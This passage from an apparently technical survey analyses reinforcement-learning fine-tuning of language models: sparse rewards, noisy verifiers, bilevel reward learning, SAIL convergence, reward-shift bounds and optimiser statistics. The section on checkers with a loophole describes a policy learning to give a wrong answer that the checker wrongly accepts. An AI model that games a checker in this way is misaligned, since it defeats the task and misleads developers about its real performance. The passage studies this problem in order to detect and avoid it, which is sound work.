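Sampling adds a further difficulty at low success rates. At a success rate of 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success, and these groups give no reward gradient at all. The same is true of groups in which every response is correct. The chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$ for $G$ responses:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
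|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

Increasing the learning rate has no effect on a group whose gradient is zero, and it did not help with low-variance prompts in the 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101 with default settings and at most 0.053 with learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times as high. Higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy's choices more random, gave at most 0.077, and stronger entropy bonuses gave at most 0.080.

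An SFT phase before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. Part of this came directly from SFT, but the reward gained during PPO was also roughly 5 to 18 times as large as without SFT. A shorter SFT phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The number of prompts with low reward variance also fell considerably, which supports the explanation that SFT works partly by giving the policy some successes to reinforce. These results come from small models and automatic metrics, so the exact proportions may not carry over to current systems.

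In theory, the natural policy gradient would remove the flat regions, but it requires inverting a $P\times P$ matrix for a model with $P$ parameters. Razin and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for large language models. With 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

Developers can also filter out uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples replacements. If the replacements come from the same pool of prompts, the expected direction of the reward gradient stays the same, but the update becomes larger because groups with zero gradient are no longer included in the average. Filtering requires more sampling. At a success rate of 0.001, a program has to generate about 125 groups of eight responses to keep one. Filtering avoids computing gradients for uniform groups, but it does not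 make successes more frequent.

A program can avoid much of this sampling by choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty in advance. In their simulation, Suk and Duan trained only on contexts with initial success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where the reward variance is at least 160 times its value at a success rate of 0.001. They did not compare this with training on unselected contexts, so the simulation does not measure the benefit of selection. Selection also leaves out prompts the policy almost always fails. The policy can improve on those only if what it learns from easier prompts carries over, and in the simulation some contexts never improved.

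## Theorems on noisy and moving rewards

The guarantees for policy training described so far assume that every response has one fixed score. Real scores contain errors, and developers sometimes replace the reward model partway through a run. Noise that averages to zero for each response makes the policy gradient more variable but leaves it correct on average. Errors that depend on whether the response is correct can shrink the gradient or reverse it. If the reward changes during training, the policy no longer has a fixed objective to converge on.

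### Zero-mean noise

Suppose the training program receives $r(y)+\varepsilon$ instead of $r(y)$, where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for every response. The extra term in the gradient estimate, $\varepsilon\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, also averages to zero. If $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$, the variance of the estimate rises by $s^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2$. In the one-logit example with $p=1/2$ and $s=0.5$, this doubles the variance, and averaging over twice as many responses brings it back to its original value.

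Such noise harms GRPO more, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that includes the noise. At $p=0.001$ the clean standard deviation is 0.032. Noise with $s=0.5$ raises it to 0.50, so the average step in the idealised large group falls to about a sixteenth of its noiseless size. In small groups, noise also produces random steps. A group of eight wrong answers normally contributes no gradient, but a little noise makes the eight scores differ, and the division scales those differences up to the usual size.

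Sampling adds randomness even when the reward is perfect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this randomness to genetic drift in a small population. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p=1/2$, the share of correct answers in a group typically differs from $p$ by 0.18 with eight samples and by 0.06 with 64.

### Errors that depend on correctness

A pass-or-fail checker that makes mistakes cannot have zero-mean errors, because it can only err downwards on a correct answer and upwards on a wrong one. Let TPR be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Youden's index is $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. (This $J$ has nothing to do with the policy objective $J(\theta)$.) If the policy's success rate is $p$, its average observed reward is

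$$q=\text{FPR}+J\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\nabla q=J\,\nabla p.$$

REINFORCE therefore follows the correct gradient multiplied by $J$, for any network, as long as the two error rates stay constant. At $J=0.5$, it needs twice as many steps of the same size. At $J=0$, the average gradient is zero, and when $J$ is negative, the average gradient points in the opposite direction from the correct one.

If the error rates are known, replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-\text{FPR})/J$ makes the rewards correct on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that corrected runs stayed close to runs with clean rewards. But applying this correction before standard GRPO normalisation has no effect when $J$ is positive, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove any shift and positive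 rescaling.

Rad and colleagues work out what the errors do to GRPO. In a large group, a correct answer has an average advantage of $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma_r$ and a wrong one $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. The difference between them is $J/\sigma_r$. In the one-logit example, the slope in $z$ is this difference times $p(1-p)$. Since $dp/dz=p(1-p)$ as well, the probability of a wrong answer, $u=1-p$, follows

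$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,u^2(1-u)^2,\qquad \sigma_r^2=q(1-q),\quad q=\text{TPR}-J\,u.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so for any $u$ strictly between 0 and 1 the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J>0$, $u$ falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
- If $J=0$, $u$ has no average tendency to move, although sampling noise still pushes it about.
- If $J<0$, $u$ rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

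Noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not its endpoint while $J$ is positive, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They describe the slowdown as a constant factor, with $J=0.5$ roughly doubling the number of steps. This is right for REINFORCE, but their own equation implies a factor that varies during training. Compared with a clean checker, learning runs at a speed of $J\sqrt{u(1-u)}/\sigma_r$:

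| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Speed at $u=0.99$ | Speed at $u=0.5$ | Speed at $u=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 15% | 60% | 15% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 55% | 42% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 6.5% | 42% | 55% |

With errors of 20% in both directions and $u=0.5$, the observed reward has the same standard deviation as a clean one, so the speed is exactly $J$. At $u=0.01$, clean rewards are nearly all 1, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation of 0.10, which magnifies the few failures. False negatives raise the standard deviation to 0.40, so most of this magnification disappears.

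The same effect changes how quickly the last errors vanish. With false negatives, $\sigma_r$ approaches the constant $\sigma_0=\sqrt{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}$ as $u$ falls, and the equation becomes $du/dt\approx-\eta(J/\sigma_0)u^2$. Its solution is

$$u\approx\frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J}\cdot\frac1t.$$

Without false negatives, $\sigma_r$ shrinks like $\sqrt{Ju}$, so $du/dt\approx-\eta\sqrt J\,u^{3/2}$ and

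$$u\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2J}\cdot\frac1{t^2}.$$

With a learning rate of 1, $u$ takes 63 units of time to fall from $1/2$ to $0.001$ with a clean checker, and about 680 with one that has a 20% error rate in each direction.

False positives do similar harm when the policy nearly always fails. They keep $\sigma_r$ from shrinking, so the slope becomes proportional to $p$. The waiting time then grows like $1/p_0$ instead of $2/\sqrt{p_0}$, where $p_0$ is the initial success rate. With 20% errors in both directions, idealised GRPO takes about 670,000 units of time, instead of 2,000, to raise the success rate from one in a million to 1/2.

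A KL penalty makes the endpoint of training depend on the noise as well. Without GRPO's normalisation, the best logit is $z_0+J/\beta$ instead of $z_0+1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference success rate of 0.001, the optimal policy succeeds 96% of the time under a clean checker ($J=1$), 29% at $J=0.6$ and 2% at $J=0.3$. Lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $J$ restores the original optimum. Rad and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO with their form of the penalty. Training settles above the reference policy's success rate if $J$ is positive and at that rate if $J=0$. If $J$ is negative, meaning the checker is misleading, training settles below the reference rate, but the penalty prevents complete collapse.

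### Code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, groups of eight and no KL penalty. They took the verdict of each problem's tests as the truth and flipped it at random at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. Accuracy on 594 held-out problems started at about 12.8%:

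| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Final accuracy | Change in points | Share of clean gain | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% | 61% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −158% | −8% |

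The last column is a rough check on the theory and does not come from the paper. It gives the initial learning speed relative to learning with a clean checker, assuming the policy solves every problem with probability 0.128. For a finite group, the slope is $J\,p(1-p)/(q(1-q))$ times the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group, computed here for groups of eight.

At $J=0.3$, the runs ended at 16.0% and 14.6%, well below the 20.8% reached with clean rewards. These results are consistent with "rate, not fate", because slower learning over a fixed number of steps would produce about the same gaps. Accuracy was still rising in these runs, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where it would level off. At 27% of the clean speed, the run with false positives would need roughly 5,000 steps to catch up. A run that long could show whether noise only slows learning or also lowers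 the accuracy at which it levels off. The theory also treats each training problem separately, so it doesn't predict accuracy on held-out problems.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The paper attributes this to the late-stage rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since a checker with no false negatives has the faster $1/t^2$ tail. The initial speeds match the observed order because most answers are wrong at a success rate of 13%, so false positives add far more variance to the reward than false negatives do.

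The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change at $J=-0.1$ but not its size. At 8% of the clean speed, accuracy should have fallen by about a point, but the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew too long as the policy got worse. The software gave truncated responses a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

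### Checkers with a loophole

The equation assumes that a checker accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, which held in the experiments because verdicts were flipped at random. Real checkers tend to accept particular wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers 90% of the time, always accepts one peculiar wrong answer and rejects every other wrong answer. At the start, the policy is correct half the time and gives the peculiar answer 1% of the time, so the false-positive rate is 2% and $J$ is 0.88. But the peculiar answer has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer, so a tabular policy with exact gradients eventually gives the peculiar answer almost every time. The false-positive rate is then close to 100% and $J$ is about −0.1.

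The optimiser has done nothing wrong here. Expected observed reward is a fixed objective, and training maximises it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO, which amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. An estimate of $J$ on the starting model's answers therefore says little about $J$ late in training. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time, in which case their equation gives only the current direction of learning, but all their experiments used fixed rates. (Other experiments with corrupted rewards go beyond independent flips.)

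### Rewards that change during training

In RLHF, developers can respond to such loopholes by collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and refitting the reward model. This improves the scores where the policy now is, but also changes the objective. The standard guarantee relies on a limit to how far one fixed loss can fall. If the loss at step $t$ is $f_t$, each change of reward can raise the loss again without any change in the policy. Let $V$ be the sum of the largest possible such rises. With step sizes up to $1/L$, the bound becomes

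$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_t(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\,(f_0(\theta_0)-f^*+V)}{\eta T}+L\eta\sigma^2,$$

where $f^*$ is a lower bound on all the losses.

A few refits do limited damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no KL penalty, ten refits that each change expected reward by at most 0.2 give $V\le2$. Three times as many steps then bring the first term down to at most its value without refits in the worst case, where $f_0(\theta_0)-f^*$ is 1. If the reward keeps drifting by a fixed amount per step, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound never becomes small. Even a small bound only means that the policy was usually near a stationary point of whichever objective was current. (Stale samples and numerical mismatch bias the gradient even when the reward is fixed.)

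### Reward learning as a two-level problem

One way to recover a fixed objective is to treat the policy's response to the reward as part of the reward-fitting problem. For reward parameters $\phi$, let $\pi^*_\phi$ be the best policy under $r_\phi$ with a KL penalty, and let $\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)$ be the expected Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of responses. The problem is to minimise

$$F(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

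This is a *bilevel*, or two-level, problem, because computing $F$ requires solving the policy problem first. The product rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\log\big(\pi^*_\phi(y_1)\,\pi^*_\phi(y_2)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary reward-model gradient on the current policy's responses. The second, which ordinary refitting ignores, accounts for how changing the reward changes which responses appear in the comparisons.

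When the policy can represent any distribution, $\pi^*_\phi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, and the second term is easy to write down because

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*_\phi(y)=\frac1\beta\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\phi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]\big).$$

For a network with limited capacity, one needs to know how its best weights move as the reward changes. PARL, a 2024 framework, computes this by inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for large models. A 2025 analysis by Gaur and colleagues avoided the matrix by comparing two nearby policies and dividing by their separation $s$. According to *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026), this leaves a squared bias of order $s^2$ and a sampling error of order $1/(s^2B)$ for $B$ samples. Bringing both down to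 $\epsilon$, the bound on the squared gradient of $F$, requires $s^2$ of order $\epsilon$ and $B$ of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The method takes about $1/\epsilon$ steps, so it needs $1/\epsilon^3$ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors.

### The convergence of SAIL

SAIL (self-improving alignment), which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. It takes the formula for a reward in terms of its optimal policy, with the SFT model as the reference, and substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Only the policy remains. It generates pairs of responses, annotators choose between them, and training maximises

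$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove two kinds of guarantee for a version with an extra penalty. They assume a *log-linear* policy, whose scores are linear in the trainable weights, as when developers train only a model's last layer. The weights must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. Everywhere in that region, moving the weights in any direction must change the policy at no less than some minimum rate. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top$, has a positive lower bound. They also assume a smooth objective and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded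 variance.

Without the extra penalty, they can show that the objective is strongly concave only while $\beta$ times the distance from the starting weights is below about 0.174. For $\beta=0.1$ and features of length at most 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most about 32 within that region. The penalty is $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which reverses the usual order by putting the reference first. For a log-linear policy, its second derivative is $\gamma$ times the Fisher information, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the objective strongly concave throughout the allowed region, which implies gradient domination.

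With this penalty, about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough to bring the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$. The paper uses a version of the gradient that respects the limit on the weights. Ignoring constants, $\epsilon=0.01$ requires about 10,000 samples, compared with a million at the $1/\epsilon^3$ rate. An appendix proves the same rate for plain SAIL, so the improvement comes from the single-level form rather than the penalty.

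Wu and colleagues' stronger result uses the penalty to show that about $\frac1\epsilon\log\frac1\epsilon$ samples are enough to bring the objective within $\epsilon$ of its maximum. As printed, the theorem guarantees that the error shrinks only if the smoothness constant is less than about 1.62 times the strong-concavity constant, a condition that practical problems rarely meet. Standard results on strongly concave functions cover larger ratios, so the conclusion can probably be repaired. The penalty also moves the optimum. The resulting loss on SAIL's original objective is at most proportional to $\gamma^2$, but $\gamma$ must be large enough to ensure concavity.

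SAIL's objective is not quite the one developers want. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, $\beta=1$ and the true reward gap is $\log3$. The best policy for the true reward with the usual KL penalty picks the better response 75% of the time, but the policy that maximises SAIL's objective picks it about 70% of the time. This happens because no prediction can do better than chance on a pair of identical responses. A more varied policy produces fewer such pairs, so the objective favours it even though its implied reward gap is less accurate. $F$ has the same problem, and more comparisons don't remove it.

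In their experiments, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to a dataset's reference answers 23% of the time without the penalty and 34% with it. When they trained only the last layer, as the theory assumes, the best setting raised this share from 5% to 13%. The gains are useful, but the experiments don't test the predicted rates.

General two-level methods soon matched SAIL's rate. Saxena and colleagues reach $1/\epsilon^2$ for the general problem by replacing the comparison between nearby policies with the formula for the optimal policy. If the network can't represent that policy, an error remains in the gradient. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same rate while still comparing nearby policies. They evaluate both policies on the same sampled trajectories, so the noise in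 the difference shrinks as the policies get closer.

The 2025 analysis assumed gradient domination for the policy problem. Gaur and colleagues construct a smooth policy with a bad stationary point, so smoothness does not guarantee gradient domination. They instead prove that the curvature they need exists near the reference policy when the KL penalty is strong enough. Their guarantee covers the best policy in that neighbourhood, and a better one may lie outside it.

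### Error bounds under reward shift

Many developers don't refit the reward model at all, so what matters is how wrong its scores become as the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one. The measured objective uses the learned reward, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt. It also clips the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the KL estimate. The true objective uses the true reward and the exact KL penalty. For a policy chosen in advance and rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

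| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | $(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha$, with $\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}$ |
| Reward shift | $C\,e$ |
| KL clipping | $\beta$ times the average amount by which the log-ratio's size exceeds $\tau$ |

Here $e$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The factor $C$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

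The sampling term is easy to control. With $n=10{,}000$, $K=8$, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.040. A version of the theorem covers policies chosen after seeing the data. Under that version, picking the best of 100 checkpoints on the same evaluation data raises the term to about 0.060.

The reward-shift term grows much faster. If prompts come from the same distribution and the reference policy supplied the training responses, $C^2$ is the average of $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses. A policy that raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.5 has $C\approx16$. With $e=0.1$, the term is 1.6, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Jensen's inequality implies that $C$ is at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/2)$, so at $e=0.1$ the bound becomes uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 4.6, although the actual error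 may still be small.

Lowering the clipping threshold $\tau$ reduces the sampling term but distorts the penalty more. Setting the derivative of the total bound to zero gives the rule of clipping a share $2\alpha$ of responses, or about 4% in this example. Tang and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic when the same data are used to set $\tau$ and measure the score. For a fixed total number of responses, the bound is smallest when each response comes from a different prompt. This applies to evaluation but not to GRPO training, which needs several responses per prompt to compute advantages.

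These are bounds on measurement error, not on convergence, so they apply whether or not training has found a good policy.

### Assumptions that a run can check

Developers can estimate $J$ by rechecking a sample of responses with a better checker or by hand. If the original checker misjudges 20% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, rechecking 200 of each gives a standard error of about 0.04. Rad and colleagues recommend doing this early, and the loophole example shows why developers need to repeat it on the current policy's responses. Grouping the false positives by type of answer would also show whether the checker accepts some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others.

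A run can also record the average log-ratio, which estimates the KL divergence and so gives a lower bound on $C$. Estimating $C$ directly is much harder because a few responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average. The reward model's error $e$ cannot be observed from preference labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on the true reward. Held-out comparisons test only differences between scores.

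Assumptions about a whole region of weight space are harder still to verify. The SAIL theorem requires a lower bound on the Fisher information at every allowed setting of the weights, but a developer can estimate it only at the weights a run visits. An ordinary output layer fails this condition everywhere, because adding the same vector to every token's weights leaves the policy unchanged. This failure is harmless and easy to remove by holding the redundant directions fixed, but other directions may also have almost no effect once the policy is nearly certain of its answers. Gaur and colleagues require a similar condition only at the starting weights, where a finite sample can certify it, and their algorithm stops if the policy leaves the region where the proof applies. To do this, they restrict the policy to a small, fixed number of trainable coordinates, which is very different from how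 developers usually fine-tune a language model.

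## Measurements of gradients and parameter updates

Researchers can record the gradients, the optimiser's internal statistics and the weights during a training run. These records can help answer questions that the theorems leave open, such as how noisy the gradient estimates are and how sharply the objective curves along the training path. Many published measurements compare reinforcement learning with SFT, and several concern the optimiser Adam, which nearly all language-model training uses.

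### Adam's running averages

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

This leaves out a correction that matters early in training. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The first average, $m_t$, is the *momentum*, and with the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$ it mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives each parameter its own step size. If a parameter's gradient is steady, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by $\eta$ per step however small the gradient is. If the gradient is pure noise, averaging shrinks the typical step to about $0.23\,\eta$. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses neither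 momentum nor per-parameter step sizes and moves each parameter by $\eta g_t$.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do We Need Adam?* whether RLVR needs these features. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with SFT and with GRPO, using the same AdamW settings. At step 50, the standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was $5.11\times10^{-6}$ in SFT and $2.29\times10^{-7}$ in RLVR, about 22 times smaller. They suggested that a single step size for all parameters might therefore work nearly as well in RLVR.

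The standard deviation alone doesn't support that. If every RLVR gradient were simply 22 times smaller than its SFT counterpart, the standard deviation would also be 22 times smaller, but Adam would make the same relative adjustments. The relative spread is what matters, and it is still wide in RLVR. In a GRPO run on code, the effective step sizes $\eta/(\sqrt v+\varepsilon)$ ranged from about 0.1 to 100. With $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the formula can't exceed 100, so parameters with even smaller gradients would also have step sizes of about 100.

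### Momentum and sampling noise

The second measurement was the cosine similarity between the momentum $m_{t-1}$ and the next gradient $g_t$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mukherjee and colleagues found 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to a changing optimisation landscape in reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses change as it is updated and old gradients stop being useful.

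Sampling noise could produce the same result on a landscape that isn't moving at all. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the noise with a *noise scale* $\nu$, the variance of a single response's gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient is approximately

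$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the *average* estimate and the true gradient, and equals 1 if the estimates are unbiased. Two independent batches then have an expected cosine of about $1/(1+\nu/B)$. Momentum with $\beta_1=0.9$ reduces noise as much as averaging 19 batches would, so its expected cosine with a new gradient is about $1/\sqrt{(1+\nu/B)(1+\nu/(19B))}$. With a fixed policy and unbiased estimates, this gives:

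| $\nu/B$ | Batch and true gradient | Two batches | Momentum and new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

A noise ratio of several hundred or more would therefore put the cosine near zero even if the landscape did not change, and random fluctuation could make it slightly negative. The SFT figure is stranger. With 256 examples per batch, it implies a noise scale of about 1.5 examples, so a single example would give a fair estimate of the whole gradient. This could happen if all the examples share one large gradient component, such as one from learning the dataset's format.

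Freezing the policy and comparing the gradients of two independent batches would settle the matter, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not do this. Their cosines come from one step of one run per method, and from the 430 million parameters stored on one of four GPUs. The small step size is also evidence against the loss landscape changing quickly. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, ten AdamW steps typically move a weight by at most about $10^{-5}$. A change that small could still turn the expected gradient, but it would have to do so by roughly 90 degrees to explain the cosines.

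Other measurements show that the noise is large. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems by the cosine between their gradients and the gradient on a validation set. It checks the reliability of these cosines by estimating each one twice, with fresh responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. GRPO often uses only 8 or 16 responses per problem. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of responses, the correlation of 0.30 at 32 responses implies one of about 0.10 at 8.

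*GUPO* (2026) compares gradients from different prompts in the same GRPO mini-batch. Of 563 pairs, 262 had a negative cosine, and the paper describes these pairs as being in conflict. But unrelated random vectors would also have a negative cosine half the time, and 46.5% is within two standard errors of that. Most of the pairs may simply be nearly perpendicular. Clearer structure appears among responses to the *same* prompt, where *BPPO* (2026) reports that the gradients of two correct or two incorrect responses are much more alike than those of one correct and one incorrect response. (If these gradients include the advantage, its opposite signs produce part of that contrast.)

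*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2020) had already found similar noise in simulated robotics. At the usual batch sizes, PPO's gradient estimates from separate batches were only weakly correlated. The paper also found that the surrogate objective PPO maximises could differ in shape from the true reward around the policy. The GradAlign result is a language-model counterpart to the first finding. The second takes much more compute to check on a language model, since estimating the true reward at each point means sampling many long responses.

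### Useful batch sizes

While a batch is much smaller than the noise scale, quadrupling its size roughly doubles the estimated gradient's cosine with the true gradient. Once it is much larger, adding responses hardly helps, and the cosine levels off at $c$. Wei and colleagues use this relationship to compare GRPO with PPO. PPO's value model, or *critic*, predicts the final reward from a partly written response. *Bootstrapping* replaces some of the actual outcome with these predictions, which lowers the noise but adds the critic's errors as bias. For example, if PPO has $c=0.8$ and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has $c=1$ and a noise scale of 1,000, then at a batch size of 100 the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of 1,500, and GRPO's is higher beyond that.

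Longer responses can need larger batches. With a final reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the simplest policy-gradient estimate is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $C$ bounds the average squared norm of one token's gradient. This follows from the same random-walk argument that Suk and Duan use for step sizes. If the true gradient doesn't change with response length, the bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to $H$.

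The experiments covered more than 1,200 runs, of which 96 trained language models. On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model and batches of 4 to 4,096 responses, PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. GRPO matched the most lightly bootstrapped version of PPO at batch sizes of 256 and above, and overtook the most heavily bootstrapped one at 1,024 and above. On long tasks in a computer terminal, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch size tested. This terminal comparison used one training run per setting. The critics received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer, which made it easier to reduce variance. Wei and colleagues measured gradients directly in two simulated control tasks, where the noise scale was higher at longer horizons, as the bound suggests.

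The amount of information in the rewards also limits what a policy can learn from them. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat an argument from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 essay by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, that an episode of reinforcement learning supplies a roughly constant number of bits, while SFT supplies an amount proportional to the number of tokens. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit on average, and only about 0.011 bits when the success rate is 0.001. With 256 prompts per step, four responses each and about 270 steps, the mathematics runs in *Do We Need Adam?* received at most 35 kilobytes of information from the checker. This doesn't limit how many weights change, because a single verdict scales a gradient that reaches almost every weight.

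### SGD against AdamW

Whatever the explanation for the optimiser statistics, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by replacing AdamW. They used GRPO on mathematics with three models and four optimisers: AdamW, SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. The average scores on six benchmarks, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, were:

| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
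|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

These averages are too noisy to rank the optimisers. Two of the six benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems per year. One extra correct answer on either raises the average by 0.56 points, more than the gap between SGD and AdamW on Qwen3-8B. If each problem is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of each average in the Qwen3-8B row is about 2.3 points. RMSProp has the highest average in that row but would have the lowest without AIME 2024. The tables report no repeated runs or error bars.

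The results still show that SGD can work in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. SGD usually does badly in supervised training of large transformers, but here it stayed close to AdamW on every model. It also stayed close with PPO and in a 500-step run on problems that became harder as the model improved. In that run, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, SGD scored 63.0 and AdamW 64.5. On four coding benchmarks, SGD's single-attempt accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B was about 8 to 9 points higher than AdamW's. However, the AdamW runs all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the SGD rate of 0.1 came from a sweep over five values, so better tuning might have helped AdamW. SGD's practical advantage is that it needs less memory, because it does not store AdamW's two running averages. This lowered peak memory by 15.7 GB when training the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

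The evidence that momentum is harmful is weaker. Momentum lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 8.7 points with responses of up to 3,000 tokens, but the two AIME sets account for the entire drop. With longer responses the drop was 2.7 points, and on Qwen3-1.7B momentum helped slightly. If sampling noise explains the near-zero cosine, momentum should make little difference at small learning rates, where it acts mainly like a tenfold increase in the learning rate.

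### How many weights change

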